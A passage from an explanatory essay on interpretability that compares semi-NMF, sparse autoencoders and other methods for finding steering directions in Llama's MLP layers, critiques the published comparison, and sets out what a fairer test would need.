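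They tested 100 semi-NMF directions per layer. For comparison, they took 100 random directions from public SAEs, trained their own SAEs with 100 directions on the same small set of sentences, and computed difference-in-means directions for the concepts that semi-NMF and the SAEs had found. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer they tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though difference-in-means used labelled examples.

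The next table gives semi-NMF's average scores in Llama, as the harmonic mean of the two ratings, for two settings of the winner-take-all rule.

| Layer | Largest 1% of neurons kept | Largest 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

These scores are out of 2, so the typical effect was modest. In the first three of these layers, the standard deviation was about as large as the average, so many directions hardly steered the model at all. Sparser directions did better in every layer, which supports assuming sparsity in MLP layers.

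The comparison has some weak points. Shafran and colleagues chose the best strength and sign on the same texts that they scored, so some of every method's score is luck. They didn't include random directions as a baseline, so we don't know how much. In the later layers, they based each description on the output tokens that the direction promotes or suppresses most. Adding a direction that promotes words about music will tend to produce text about music, whether or not the model uses that direction when it reads about music. The semi-NMF directions also came from sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts, which may have made them easier to describe and steer with than randomly chosen SAE directions.

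They left out PCA and ICA because, they say, earlier work by Wu and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues had shown that both do worse than SAEs in causal tests. This is partly right for PCA, although AxBench used a different kind of PCA from the one they would have needed. For ICA, the 2023 evidence was about how well descriptions predicted scores, and AxBench did not test ICA. ICA's ability to steer language models remains largely untested, and the success of semi-NMF doesn't show that it would have beaten ICA.

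### What a stronger test would need

To compare the methods fairly, researchers would fit PCA, ICA, semi-NMF and an SAE to the same embeddings from the same layer, with the same number of directions for each. They would also test random directions drawn after whitening, and adjust the steering so that every direction changes the model's predictions by the same amount. They would fix each component's name before steering, based on the inputs where it scores high. They would choose steering strengths on one set of prompts and measure the effects on another, using raters who don't know which method produced which text.

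Side effects need as much attention as the intended effect, because they can reveal a small error in a direction that the intended effect barely shows. In the network with features at 15° and 75°, adding a unit vector at angle φ changes the first feature by sin(75° − φ)/sin 60° and the second by sin(φ − 15°)/sin 60°. Turning the direction from 15° to 25° lowers the effect on the first feature slightly, from 1 to 0.88, but raises the effect on the second from 0 to 0.20.

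Researchers could apply this to a real model by adding a small amount of each of a component's closest neighbours to it, one at a time, and steering with each mixture. If the component is a unit, the unmixed direction should have the fewest side effects. If the mixtures do just as well, the evidence supports the subspace but not the axis. They would have to choose which side effects to measure in advance, such as how often the text mentions related topics. Otherwise, they could always find some measure on which the component looks best.

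The size of the push also matters. In AxBench, stronger steering made every method's responses follow the instructions less well. A very large push can produce embeddings that never occur in normal use, and the model's response to them is weak evidence about normal processing. Moving a score between values that it takes on real inputs, as Engels and colleagues did with the days of the week, avoids much of this problem. Removing the component from inputs where it is naturally active should then have the opposite effect to adding it. This tests whether the model uses the direction, not just whether the direction can disturb it.

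Finally, the test needs to be checked on a network whose features are known, such as one with planted features or one trained on a task whose solution researchers have worked out. The true directions should score highest, above any mixture of them. In Chanin's audit, the perfect dictionary did not score highest on a test that researchers were already using to rank SAEs.
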